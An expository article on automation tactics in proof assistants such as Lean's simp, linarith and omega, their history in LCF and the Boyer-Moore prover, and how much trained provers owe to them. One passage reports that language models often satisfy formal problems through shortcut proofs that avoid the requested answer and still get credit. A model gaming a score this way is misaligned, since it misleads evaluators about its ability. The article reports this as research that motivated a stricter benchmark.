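# Automation tactics in proof assistants: the human strategy they encode, and how much trained provers owe to it

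## What a tactic does and what it can carry from its authors

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL4 are programs for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. Mathematicians have used them to check the four-colour theorem, and computer scientists have used them to verify a C compiler. The work is laborious because a formal proof must contain the small steps that a textbook leaves to the reader, so the people who build proof assistants also write commands called tactics. A tactic proves a statement outright or replaces it with simpler ones, and builds the formal proof automatically. Automation tactics are those that take many steps rather than one, using rules or a search of their own. The best known in Lean are simp, omega, linarith, nlinarith, aesop and grind.

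Many machine-learning systems that write formal proofs call the same tactics that people do. When such a system proves a hard theorem, part of the credit may belong to whoever wrote the tactics it used. How much depends on what those tactics do and what their authors put into them.

### One theorem, two proofs

Take four real numbers with a < b, b ≤ c and c = d. It follows that a + a < d + b. Most readers will see this at once, but a proof from first principles is, in the words of Imperial College London's *linarith*, a page of course notes, "a little bit messy". In Lean it can look like this:

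```lean
example (a b c d : ℝ) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b ≤ c) (h3 : c = d) :
    a + a < d + b := by
  rw [← h3]
  apply add_lt_add
  · exact lt_of_lt_of_le h1 h2
  · exact h1
```

The three hypotheses are named h1, h2 and h3. The goal is the statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for it, and each line after `by` is a tactic that changes the goal. The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") uses an equation to replace one expression with another. The arrow means that h3 is used from right to left, so d becomes c and the goal becomes a + a < c + b. Next, `apply` matches the conclusion of a known theorem with the goal. By the theorem `add_lt_add`, two strict inequalities can be added side by side, so two new goals, a < c and a < b, replace the old one. The `exact` lines prove the first by chaining h1 and h2, and the second with h1 itself. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

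The two theorems with the awkward names come from Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an introduction for engineers, compares their use to citing a textbook. Whoever writes the proof has to know that they exist, or find them, and has to decide which to use and in what order. The alternative is much shorter:

```lean
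example (a b c d : ℝ) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b ≤ c) (h3 : c = d) :
    a + a < d + b := by
  linarith
```

The tactic linarith assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a way to add up the inequalities to reach a contradiction. Here, twice h1 plus h2 plus h3 gives 2a < b + d, which contradicts the assumption that a + a is at least d + b. The user doesn't name any theorems or choose the order of the steps.

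### What the kernel checks

Both scripts are instructions for building a proof term, the complete argument written in Lean's underlying logic. In that logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. The kernel, a small part of Lean, does only this check. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (OpenAI, 2022) compares proof terms to assembly code because people find them hard to write directly.

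The kernel receives only the term, with no record of whether a person typed four careful lines or a program tried ten thousand combinations. The difference doesn't matter logically, since according to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another". Different scripts can even produce the same term. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter, proves one small statement about "and" with a longer and a shorter script, and Lean prints an identical term for both. For the inequality above, the terms differ because linarith argues by contradiction and the longer script does not, but the kernel accepts both. Rocq also keeps the trusted part small and allows everything around it to be arbitrarily complex, a division its documentation calls the de Bruijn criterion.

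This arrangement lets people put almost any strategy into a tactic without putting the mathematics at risk. A tactic may rest on a rule of thumb that often fails, or contain outright errors, and the worst result is normally a confusing error message. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes an early machine prover that has the kernel check the term after every tactic, because tactics sometimes generate incorrect proofs.

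Kernel acceptance shows that a statement has a proof, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. A few tactics, such as bv_decide, also run compiled code and record the answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof; users can find these cases by listing a theorem's axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends a separate tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and replays the proof. These precautions all concern correctness and don't show where the idea for a proof came from.

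### Habits, algorithms and curated facts

People put at least three different things into a tactic, and the differences matter when judging who deserves credit for a proof.

A tactic can carry a working habit, meaning a way of proceeding that a mathematician would recognise as their own: simplify before doing anything else, or split the problem into cases. *Lean-SMT* (2025), which presents a tactic of a different kind, notes that tactics often work by simulating common proof techniques such as case analysis or induction. Users can also assemble habits from small parts. The following line, from a tutorial by Lean, is meant for goals of the form "p or q or r":

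```lean
repeat (first | apply Or.inl; assumption | apply Or.inr | assumption)
```

The line tells Lean to look for a hypothesis that proves the left-hand alternative. If there is none, Lean moves to the right-hand side and starts again, and when nothing is left to split, it looks for a hypothesis that matches the whole remaining goal. A student would do much the same. The line succeeds if any of the three alternatives is among the hypotheses, but it can fail on other goals that are provable. Given "p or not p" and no hypotheses, it discards p and leaves "not p", which nobody can prove without further information, although the original statement is a theorem of classical logic. Somebody chose the order of these attempts, and a different order would fail on different goals.

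Other tactics encode an algorithm that no person would carry out by hand. The tactic omega proves statements about whole numbers that involve only addition, multiplication by constants, and comparison, by eliminating variables one after another from a system of equations and inequalities. Each elimination can combine every lower bound on a variable with every upper bound, so ten of each may produce a hundred new inequalities. Mathematicians do not think about integers this way. Its authors contribute some theory about a whole class of problems and a program that applies it. The tactic in *Lean-SMT* goes further by passing the goal to cvc5, a general-purpose solver outside Lean, and turning the solver's answer into a proof that the kernel can check.

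A tactic can also carry facts that people have selected for it. Lean proves (x + 0) * (0 + y * 1 + z * 0) = x * y with the bare command `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions by repeated rewriting. The user doesn't have to cite any lemmas, because people have already tagged identities such as x + 0 = x in the library for `simp` to use. The tagged lemmas, together with some built-in procedures, form the simp set, which `simp` uses by default. People can add to this set without changing the tactic's code. For example, Lean's tutorial defines an operation that appends a list's reversal to the list, and proves that reversing the result changes nothing. At first a user has to give `simp` this theorem by name. Once the theorem's author tags it, `simp` uses it automatically in every file that imports it. Mathlib contains a great many such tags, which together record a community's judgement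 about which facts are useful and in which direction to use them.

Most real tactics mix the three. Simp combines the habit of simplifying with the curated facts that make the habit productive, and linarith is mainly an algorithm. What the user has to supply can also change. Suppose the goal is |x| < ε, and the hypotheses say that ε is positive and that x and −x are both less than ε/2. Linarith is of little use here on its own, because it has no rule for absolute values. In the notes from Imperial College London, the solution is to rewrite the goal with the lemma `abs_lt` as "−ε < x and x < ε", split it in two, and use linarith to prove both halves. Here the user supplies a fact and a habit, and the tactic supplies the algorithm. If somebody wrapped all three steps in a new tactic, the next user would need only one word, because the tactic would also supply the insight about absolute values.

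### Inherited and discovered skill

A trained prover is a machine-learning system that proposes tactics or whole proofs and learns, at least in part, from whether the proof assistant accepts them. In the step-by-step version, a neural network called the policy reads the current goal and suggests several tactics as text. Lean runs each one and either returns a new goal or rejects the tactic with a diagnostic, such as an unknown name or a timeout (*Fix, Not Just Resample*, 2026). The search continues from the accepted steps. Completed proofs become training material or earn a reward, which makes the policy more likely to suggest what worked. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, counted along the longest branch when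 a goal splits. The longer proof of the inequality above would score −3, and the proof by linarith would score −1. This kind of training therefore favours the strongest tactic that works, whether or not the policy could have found the longer argument.

Inherited skill is the part of a prover's success that comes from strategy people wrote into tactics, lemma collections or example proofs. Discovered skill is the part that comes from choices the prover learned through its own search and reward. A single proof can contain both. In an early example from OpenAI, the prover had to show that a number with a certain property exists. The model itself generated the expression n + 1, and the tactic ring_exp did the algebra to confirm that it works. The algebra is inherited, while the choice of n + 1 may be discovered, though a sceptic could reply that n + 1 is the first thing anyone would try, and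 that a model trained on human proofs has seen it many times.

Researchers usually report a prover's success as a solve rate, most often pass@k, the share of problems for which the assistant accepts at least one of k attempts. This number doesn't distinguish inherited from discovered skill, because every accepted proof counts the same. One of the sample proofs that Hubert and colleagues published alongside their paper shows how much the solve rate can leave out. It solves a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ < 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. AlphaProof first uses Mathlib's weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to bound aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ by a² + b² + c² + d². Then it calls nlinarith, a relative of linarith that also multiplies inequalities together, and the tactic finishes the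 proof using five hints (lemmas or terms that the user passes to a tactic as arguments). One hint is the bound just obtained, and the other four expand the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

Another proof in the same collection, of a 2002 Putnam problem, shows that for any five points on a sphere, some closed hemisphere contains at least four of them. It fills most of a page, though it counts the same as the Olympiad proof in the score. AlphaProof picks two of the points, uses a determinant to find a direction perpendicular to both, and sorts the other three by the side on which they lie. This is a recognisable geometric argument that follows a plan, but its individual cases still end in calls to linarith, omega and similar tactics, so length alone doesn't show that a proof is independent of them. The Olympiad proof is short but not trivial, since somebody or something had to pick the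 right inequality and hints.

The wording of a problem can also obscure what a prover's score measures. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, consider minimising a quadratic function, where an applied mathematician wants the explicit formula x = A⁻¹b. If the formal statement asks only for a proof that a minimum exists, a general library theorem about continuous functions can supply the proof without producing the formula. They report that language models frequently take such routes and receive credit for solving the problem. These proofs are valid, but the score then reflects the library theorem more than any ability to find the solution, so their benchmark requires an explicit answer before the proof.

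Better evidence has to come from comparison. A tactic-only baseline is the share of problems that a fixed list of tactics solves with no learned component. If that share is high, a prover using those tactics can get much of its benchmark score without any learned skill. A tactic ablation withholds chosen tactics from a prover during training, testing or both to see what changes. Neither comparison cleanly separates the skill in the tactics from the skill the prover has learned, because the two depend on each other. The hints in the Olympiad proof, for example, help a prover a great deal if it has nlinarith and very little if it does not. Both comparisons also miss what a prover learns from human examples. Before its reinforcement learning began, AlphaProof trained on about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from human-written Mathlib proofs, and a prover can keep habits from such training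 even after the automation is removed.

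## How proof habits were first written into programs

Programmers began putting mathematicians' habits into software long before Lean existed. *ADEPT* (Norton, 1966) describes a program that proved almost 100 theorems of group theory, using many techniques borrowed from human mathematicians. In contrast, the method that the logician J. A. Robinson had published a year earlier was designed for computers. Textbook proof rules take small steps so that a reader can check each one at a glance, and Robinson argued that a computer doesn't need this restriction.

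His method, resolution, assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. It first turns every statement into clauses, lists of alternatives at least one of which must hold. It then derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", after choosing values for the variables that make the two A's match. Suppose that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. To prove that 12 is even, a resolution prover adds the clause "12 is not even". It combines this with "x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even", taking x to be 12, and gets "12 is not a multiple of 4", which contradicts the assumption that 12 is a multiple of 4. In first-order logic, if a goal follows from the assumptions, some chain of such steps reaches a contradiction, so a systematic search will find it given enough time and memory, a guarantee that human rules of thumb usually lack.

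The search often took too long. Robin Milner, who later invented tactics, wrote a resolution prover at Swansea and tried to use it to prove programs correct. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) quotes him as admiring resolution but being "more interested in amplifying human intelligence" than in artificial intelligence. Robert Boyer and J Moore, working in Edinburgh, objected that a resolution prover could show that some list has length 3, but not that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. The second statement needs mathematical induction, which has a separate axiom for every property one might want to prove, and resolution provers had no way of choosing among these axioms. Moore (1973) devoted half of his thesis to making resolution provers more efficient and half to a program that proved theorems by induction without resolution.

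### Strategies as programs in Edinburgh LCF

Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF, dates from 1972. Its users split a goal into subgoals with a fixed set of commands, then either simplified the subgoals or split them again. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with it: large proofs filled the computer's memory, and users could not easily add their own commands. *Edinburgh LCF* (Gordon, Milner and Wadsworth, 1979) presented its successor, which came with a complete programming language, ML, in which users could write new commands.

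A tactic in Edinburgh LCF is a function. Applied to a goal G, it either fails or returns a list of subgoals together with a procedure P:

T(G) = ([G₁, …, Gₙ], P)

Once the user has proved the subgoals, P takes the n resulting theorems and produces a theorem that proves G. Milner called a tactic valid if P always does this. He did not want the system's soundness to depend on every user writing valid tactics, so ML allows only the rules of inference to create an object of type "theorem". Like Lean's kernel, this restriction keeps a badly written tactic from producing a false theorem. It also solved the memory problem, because LCF could keep the theorems and discard the proof steps. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof.

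Milner also supplied operators, called tacticals, for building larger strategies from smaller ones. THEN runs one tactic and applies another to whatever goals remain, ORELSE tries a second tactic if the first fails, and REPEAT applies a tactic until it fails. Cohn (1979), in *Machine Assisted Proofs of Recursion Implementation*, gives a small example. In LCF's logic the symbol ⊥ stands for an undefined value, and the goal is to show that ⊥, applied as a function to any number of arguments, is still ⊥. Her rule of thumb is that to prove t x = ⊥, one should try to prove t = ⊥. She writes this as a tactic called MINCOMBTAC, adds another called BOTREFLTAC to close the goal ⊥ = ⊥, and combines them:

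```
(REPEAT MINCOMBTAC) THEN BOTREFLTAC
```

Each repetition removes one argument until only ⊥ = ⊥ is left. The tactic can also replace a true statement with a false one. For example, the identity function gives ⊥ when applied to ⊥, but the tactic would replace this statement with the claim that the function itself is ⊥. Cohn keeps the tactic anyway because it is useful.

According to Cohn, one principle of LCF is that working backwards from goals matches "the way in which proofs are planned and abstracted by humans". Her evidence comes from case studies on compilers and recursive programs, in which she turned informal plans into tactics. These support the claim that LCF suited its users, but she did not study how mathematicians in general find proofs. She also points out that LCF's simplifier, SIMPTAC, solves the example above in a single step, so even in 1979 a general rewriting tool could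 make a carefully written strategy unnecessary.

### The Boyer-Moore waterfall

In 1972 Boyer and Moore were proving theorems about list-processing programs by hand, on a blackboard, and discussing which techniques they used and when. They then programmed those techniques into their prover as a single built-in strategy. *A Computational Logic* (Boyer and Moore, 1979) describes a version with six stages, which they pictured as a waterfall. A formula enters at the top. Each stage either changes the formula and sends the results back to the top, or lets it fall to the next stage. Induction is at the bottom, so the program uses it only when nothing else applies.

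One of their running examples is the theorem that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, or rev(rev x) = x. Write a :: t for the list with first element a and remaining elements t, and ++ for joining two lists. The definition of rev says that the reverse of the empty list is empty and that rev(a :: t) = rev t ++ [a]. None of the first five stages can do anything with the bare theorem, so it falls through to induction. The case of a non-empty list x then goes back to the top and changes as follows, where the arrow means "implies":

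```
simplification:          rev(rev(tail x)) = tail x  →  rev(rev(tail x) ++ [head x]) = x
destructor elimination:  rev(rev t) = t  →  rev(rev t ++ [a]) = a :: t
use of equalities:       rev(rev t ++ [a]) = a :: rev(rev t)
generalisation:          rev(z ++ [a]) = a :: rev z
```

Simplification expands definitions and rewrites with lemmas the program has already proved. Here it has expanded the definition of rev once. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, since a program can expand a recursive definition forever.

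Destructor elimination removes functions that take objects apart, such as head and tail. If a list x is not empty, the program can write it as a :: t, and then head x is a. The documentation of Imandra, a reasoning system that also has a waterfall, gives an arithmetic version. If x ≤ y, then y = x + (y − x), so the prover can replace a difference with a sum, which is easier to reason about. Mathematicians do the same when they write "let y = x + k".

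The next stage uses the induction hypothesis rev(rev t) = t to replace the t on the right with the longer expression rev(rev t), then discards the hypothesis. This puts rev t on both sides, so generalisation can replace it with a new variable z in the following step. The result is a statement about every list z instead of only those of the form rev t. This stronger statement may be false even though the original is true, but induction works well on it.

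Elimination of irrelevance drops hypotheses that are no longer connected to the rest of the formula. The full theorem has a condition, omitted above, that x is a properly formed list. By this point the condition concerns only t, which appears nowhere else, so the program deletes it.

The program uses induction on what remains. It chooses a variable and a form of induction based on how the functions in the formula call themselves. Both rev and ++ work through z one element at a time, so the program does induction on z, and simplification finishes the proof. If several inductions look equally good, the program applies tie-breaking rules. In one printed proof, it reports that it will choose "the one that will probably lead to eliminating the nastiest expression".

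Boyer and Moore appealed to human practice mainly for the method as a whole. They said a person might use their heuristics, and compared the program to "a reasonably good mathematics student", who could not get from Peano's axioms to the prime factorisation theorem alone, but could with a good list of theorems to prove on the way. Their reasons for particular stages tended to be more technical. Their case for the induction stage was that a recursive definition already shows which smaller cases a proof will need, whether or not people reason that way. In *The Edinburgh Pure Lisp Theorem Prover (PLTP)*, Moore justified the use of equalities and generalisation as preparation for later inductions. Simplification and destructor elimination look more like ordinary mathematical practice, though the program follows much stricter rules than a person would.

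The first version, from 1973, accepted no lemmas or hints. To prove that a sorting program produces an ordered list, it generated two lemmas: inserting an element into an ordered list keeps it ordered, and of any two numbers, one is less than or equal to the other. The run took 57 seconds. People had written every rule the program followed, so its strategy was inherited in the sense used earlier, but it found both lemmas by applying that strategy.

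In 1974 Boyer and Moore let the simplifier use theorems that the program had already proved. According to *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*, the system was no longer fully automatic after this change, and its performance depended on which lemmas the user chose. The user also had to mark each lemma for rewriting, elimination, generalisation or induction, much as Mathlib's contributors now tag lemmas for simp. According to Boyer and Moore's 1979 book, one of them spent about 12 hours getting the program to verify a small logic checker, mostly by watching proofs fail and working out which "obvious" fact was missing. The final sequence of proofs took about 10 minutes of computer time.

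The waterfall can itself be a tactic. In *The Boyer-Moore Waterfall Model Revisited*, Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot (2018) rebuilt it in HOL Light, an LCF-style proof assistant, with newer generalisation methods, and evaluated it on 150 theorems. Gordon reports that an earlier version for HOL could not compete in generality or performance with ACL2, the present-day descendant of Boyer and Moore's prover. Kappelmann (2025) counts dozens of types of hints and options for ACL2's waterfall, but the underlying search procedure is fixed, whereas an LCF user can write a different strategy.

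### Proof plans and rippling

Alan Bundy and his colleagues at Edinburgh wanted to make the reasoning behind such heuristics explicit. From the late 1980s, they gave each tactic a description of when it applies and what it should achieve. A planning program uses these descriptions to combine tactics into a proof plan, and running the plan produces the formal proof. If a step does not apply, the unmet condition can suggest a repair, such as a missing lemma.

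Their best-known technique, rippling, guides the step case of an induction. Take the theorem that x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z, and write s(x) for x + 1. Addition has the definition 0 + y = y and s(x) + y = s(x + y). The induction hypothesis is the theorem for x, and the goal is the theorem for s(x):

```
hypothesis:  x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z
goal:        s(x) + (y + z) = (s(x) + y) + z
```

The goal is a copy of the hypothesis with two extra occurrences of s. Rippling marks these extras, called wave-fronts, and allows only rewriting steps that keep the rest of the formula intact while moving the wave-fronts in a permitted direction, here outwards:

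```
s(x + (y + z)) = (s(x) + y) + z
s(x + (y + z)) = s(x + y) + z
s(x + (y + z)) = s((x + y) + z)
```

Each side of the equation is now s applied to the corresponding side of the hypothesis, so the hypothesis completes the proof.

An ordinary simplifier could handle this example too. Rippling is more useful when many equations apply, because it rejects every step that does not help make the hypothesis usable. It can also use the same equation in either direction without looping, since the wave-fronts cannot move back. Most rewriting tools need a fixed direction or an ordering on expressions to prevent loops. The book *Rippling* covers this two-way use, variants in which wave-fronts move sideways or inwards, and ways of using simplification to unblock a proof.

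Teachers tell students to make the goal look like the induction hypothesis. Rippling turns that advice into a test that a program can apply to every step, though it only helps when the goal resembles a hypothesis.

### A prover limited to human moves

Mohan Ganesalingam and the mathematician Timothy Gowers went further with a program they presented in 2013. It was meant to make only moves that a human mathematician would make, even if other moves would have let it solve more problems. It worked on elementary exercises, mostly about metric spaces, such as proving that if a function is continuous, the set of points it sends into an open set is open. Instead of searching widely, the program chose moves from a list ordered by priority. It might expand a definition, apply a hypothesis to an object already under discussion, or put off choosing a distance δ until it was clear what δ had to satisfy.

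The program then writes up its proof in ordinary English. Gowers posted some of these write-ups on his blog alongside students' proofs and asked readers which were the computer's, and many guessed wrong. This was more of a test of human resemblance than Cohn or Boyer and Moore attempted, but it tested the writing as well as the reasoning. A competent student can also solve the exercises by following the definitions, so the result is little evidence about problems that require an unexpected idea.

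### Resemblance or search power

Supporters of machine-style proving can point to results that no human-style program of the period came near. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, a descendant of the resolution tradition, settled the Robbins conjecture about Boolean algebras, which had been open since the 1930s. They can also argue that people developed their proof habits to work around weaknesses such as a poor memory for long formulas, and that a computer gains nothing by copying them. Slow early progress is not decisive either. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (2013) estimates that first-order provers took about half a century to become useful outside their own research community.

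However, a guarantee that a search will eventually succeed is of little use if the search takes too long, as Milner found. Human-style methods also make failure more informative. A user who sees a waterfall proof stall on a recognisable formula can often guess which lemma is missing, which is much harder to do from thousands of resolution clauses. Boyer and Moore's 12 hours of watching failed proofs were useful because they could understand the output.

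The two camps differed less in where their strategies came from. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* recounts that the designers of search programs often gave them complicated sets of parameters, studied the details of individual runs, and tuned the programs accordingly. A resolution prover's success may still depend heavily on human judgement about which clauses to try first, even though the prover need not imitate a mathematician.

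LCF's design also let one system support both styles. Gordon notes that during the 1990s programmers implemented resolution and several decision procedures on top of LCF-style inference rules, though this usually took more effort and sometimes performed poorly. A user could then apply a rule of thumb in one line of a proof and call a machine-style search in the next.

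## How simp rewrites an expression

Lean's simp does much the same job as the simplification stage of Boyer and Moore's waterfall. It stops when no rule applies, and it does not undo a rewrite to try a different one. The result therefore depends heavily on which rules people have written and in which direction.

### Collecting the rules

A call to `simp` first builds a list of rules. Plain `simp` uses the whole simp set, while `simp [foo, -bar]` adds the lemma foo and leaves out bar. `simp only [foo]` starts with just two standard lemmas, for a = a and p ↔ p, and adds foo, according to Lean 4 自动化内幕's *simp*, a Chinese-language guide to the source code. The list includes the goal's hypotheses only if the user adds them. If h is the hypothesis a = 0 and the goal is a + b = b, `simp` alone cannot finish the proof, but `simp [h]` can.

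Most rules are equations. Lean also treats "p if and only if q" as an equation between two statements, so simp can replace p with q. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Rewrite Rules* shows simp turning the equality of pairs (w, x) = (y, z) into "w = y and x = z". A theorem that denies something, such as "n is not less than n", becomes a rule that rewrites n < n to False. A theorem of any other form becomes a rule that rewrites its statement to True. If the whole goal becomes True, simp closes it. The list can also contain definitions to unfold and small programs called simprocs.

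### Visiting the parts

Each rule belongs to one of two passes. "Pre" rules run on an expression before simp looks inside it, and "post" rules run afterwards. Lemmas are post rules unless someone marks them otherwise, so simp mostly works from the inside out. Leaving out some details, the main loop is:

```
simplify(e):
  if the cache has a result for e, return it
  if the number of steps exceeds 100,000, fail
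  if a pre rule turns e into e', return simplify(e')
  if a built-in reduction turns e into e', return simplify(e')
  e' := e with each of its parts simplified
  if a post rule turns e' into e'', set e' := e''
  if e' differs from e, return simplify(e')
  return e'
```

The built-in reductions are computations such as replacing a local variable with its value. The second-to-last line restarts simp after any change, because a change in one place can make a rule applicable in another.

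The first section mentioned that `simp` proves (x + 0) * (0 + y * 1 + z * 0) = x * y for natural numbers. The goal changes as follows, with the rule for each step on the right:

```
(x + 0) * (0 + y * 1 + z * 0) = x * y
x * (0 + y * 1 + z * 0) = x * y          n + 0 = n
x * (0 + y + z * 0) = x * y              n * 1 = n
x * (y + z * 0) = x * y                  0 + n = n
x * (y + 0) = x * y                      n * 0 = 0
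x * y = x * y                            n + 0 = n
True                                     (a = a) = True
```

The rule 0 + n = n would have matched 0 + y * 1 at the start, with y * 1 as n, but simp simplifies y * 1 before the sum that contains it. Similarly, simp applies the rule for a = a last, after it has finished with both sides of the equation.

### Finding a rule that fits

Mathlib has more than ten thousand simp lemmas, and trying each of them on every part of every goal would take far too long. Lean therefore stores the left-hand sides of the rules in an index called a discrimination tree. It writes each left-hand side as a sequence of keys, starting with the outermost function and putting a wildcard for each variable. Take the rule that the length of a :: l is the length of l plus 1. Ignoring some type information, its keys are:

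```
length, ::, *, *
```

Rules whose keys begin the same way share a branch. To simplify the length of 5 :: t, simp follows the branch for "length" and then the one for "::", so it never tries a lemma about, say, reversing lists. A rule whose left-hand side is only a variable would sit under a wildcard at the root, and simp would try it on every expression, which is one reason to avoid such rules.

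The index can return rules that do not fit. Lean's documentation calls these trees imperfect and gives the example of the pattern x + x, which gets two wildcards, just as x + y would. Likewise, the rule x − x = 0 comes up as a candidate for a − b. A full match must then find values for the variables that make the left-hand side equal to the expression, and here there are none. If several candidates remain, simp tries them in order of a priority number that their authors can set, and uses the first that works.

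During a match, Lean unfolds only definitions that people have marked as safe to unfold, so whether a rule matches can depend on how a fact is written. For a natural number n, the statements n ≠ 0, 0 < n and 1 ≤ n are equivalent, but a rule about one will not generally match another. The tactic grind partly avoids this problem by taking known equalities into account when it matches.

### Side conditions

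Some rewrite rules hold only under a condition. For example, cancelling a factor from both sides of an equation requires the factor to be nonzero. When the left-hand side of such a rule matches, simp has to prove the condition before it can use the rule. The part of simp that attempts this is called the discharger. By default, it runs simp on the condition and succeeds if the result is True. Proving one condition may require another conditional rule, so simp limits this nesting to two levels by default.

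The Lean community's *Simp*, a user guide, gives an example in which the discharger fails. The lemma `Nat.max_eq_left` says that max a b = a if b ≤ a, and the goal is max 1 0 = 1. The call `simp only [Nat.max_eq_left]` matches the lemma with a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the condition 0 ≤ 1. Its short list of rules has nothing about ≤, so simp reports that it made no progress. The user can name a different discharger:

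```lean
example : max (1 : ℕ) 0 = 1 := by
  simp (disch := decide) only [Nat.max_eq_left]
```

Here the tactic `decide` proves 0 ≤ 1 by running a yes-or-no computation. With `omega` as the discharger, `simp` can use rules whose conditions are facts of integer arithmetic.

### Congruence lemmas and the finished proof

Each rewrite comes with a proof that the old and new expressions are equal. To use a rewrite deep inside a goal, simp needs congruence lemmas, which carry an equality from the parts of an expression to the whole. The one for multiplication says that if a = a′ and b = b′, then a * b = a′ * b′. In the worked example, simp proves x + 0 = x and 0 + y * 1 + z * 0 = y separately. The congruence lemma combines them into

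(x + 0) * (0 + y * 1 + z * 0) = x * y.

When simp rewrites the same part several times, it combines the steps by transitivity. For example, y + z * 0 = y + 0 and y + 0 = y give y + z * 0 = y. If simp reduces the whole goal to True, it has a proof that the goal equals True, and from this it builds a proof of the goal. If it stops at some other statement, that statement becomes the new goal, and the equality between the two turns any proof of the new goal into a proof of the original. Steps that hold by definition need no separate proof, since the kernel can confirm them by computing.

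When Mahboubi (2022), in *algorithmic documentation of simp*, asked how the Lean 3 version worked, Kyle Miller contrasted it with `rw`, which replaces all copies of a term at once instead of travelling into the expression. Travelling inwards has an advantage, because a congruence lemma can supply extra assumptions on the way. The lemma for "if c then a else b" can let simp assume c while it works on a. An option called contextual, off by default, makes simp use such assumptions. With it, simp proves

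x = 0 → y = 0 → x = y

by using x = 0 as a rule for everything after the first arrow and y = 0 for everything after the second, which turns x = y into 0 = 0.

Types can prevent simp from rewriting part of an expression. Suppose a vector's type records its length n, and a function takes n and then the vector. If simp replaced n with an equal expression, the vector might no longer have the type the function expects. For arguments like n, simp normally makes only changes that hold by definition, so it can leave an expression unchanged even when it looks easy to simplify.

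### Rules that are programs

A lemma has fixed left-hand and right-hand sides, while a simproc is a program that receives an expression, computes a simpler one and builds a proof that the two are equal. Lean has let users write their own simprocs since version 4.6.0, released in February 2024. The Lean community's *Simprocs for the Working Mathematician* describes `Nat.reduceDvd`, which handles statements such as "3 divides 9". It checks that both numbers are explicit numerals, computes the remainder, and returns True or False with a proof. Doing this with ordinary lemmas would require a separate one for every pair of numbers.

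Another simproc removes unnecessary existential quantifiers. Given "there is an x such that p(x), x = 5 and q(x)", it searches the conditions for an equation that fixes x, here x = 5, and returns "p(5) and q(5)". A person would do this without thinking. Lemmas that reorder the conditions could in principle do the same, but simp might use them to swap two equations forever, and it would also rearrange conditions elsewhere in the goal.

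Simprocs can also control the order in which simp works. For "if P then a else b", an ordinary post lemma would apply only after simp had simplified both a and b, although only one of them will be kept. The simproc `reduceIte` can run in the pre pass instead. It simplifies P first, as a careful reader would, and if the result is True, it returns a without simplifying b.

After each call, a simproc returns the new expression with an instruction to stop, start again on the result, or continue with other rules. The Lean community's *Simp, made simple* warns that simp does not check whether the proof a simproc supplies is correct. If that proof is wrong, the kernel later rejects the finished proof.

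### The direction of a rule

Although equality is symmetric, simp applies each rule only from left to right. The lemma a * a⁻¹ = 1 lets it replace a * a⁻¹ with 1, but not the reverse. The reverse would be useless as a general rule, because the expression 1 doesn't determine which a to use. A rule such as 1 = 1 * 1⁻¹ would be worse, because its right-hand side contains new copies of 1 that simp could keep rewriting.

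Other choices are less obvious. Mathlib has a simp lemma for the real part of a sum of complex numbers:

(z + w).re = z.re + w.re

The right-hand side is longer, but it counts as simpler because it replaces an addition of complex numbers with an addition of real numbers, about which the library has many more facts. For the law a * (b + c) = a * b + a * c, neither direction is better in general. Expanding helps when terms will cancel, and factoring helps when deciding whether a product is zero. Anyone who adds such a law to the simp set chooses a direction for every later call that uses the default rules.

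### Sorting a sum

Neither direction of the law a + b = b + a works as an ordinary rule, because simp would turn a + b into b + a and back again until it ran out of steps. Lean recognises rules whose two sides differ only in the arrangement of their variables, and it applies them only if the result is smaller in a fixed order on expressions. This is called ordered rewriting. Lean 4 自动化内幕 warns that commutativity makes simp loop, but the code it quotes contains the check that prevents this.

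Three laws together are enough to sort any sum:

```
associativity:        (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
commutativity:        x + y = y + x
left-commutativity:   x + (y + z) = y + (x + z)
```

Suppose that a comes before b and b before c in the order. One way to sort (b + c) + a is:

```
(b + c) + a
b + (c + a)      associativity
b + (a + c)      commutativity, because a comes before c
a + (b + c)      left-commutativity, because a comes before b
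```

Associativity moves all the brackets to the right. The other two laws swap neighbours that are out of order, much like bubble sort. Commutativity swaps the last two terms, and left-commutativity swaps any earlier pair. Simp rejects a swap that would undo one of these steps, because the result would be larger. Two sums of the same terms therefore end up identical. With the same three laws for multiplication, Lean's tutorial proves x * y + z * w * x = x * w * z + y * x by turning both sides into x * y + w * (x * z).

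Isabelle's simplifier uses the same method, and the Isabelle tutorial gives examples beyond sums and products. One is x − y − z = x − z − y, and another is the fact that inserting two elements into a set in either order gives the same set.

### Knuth-Bendix completion

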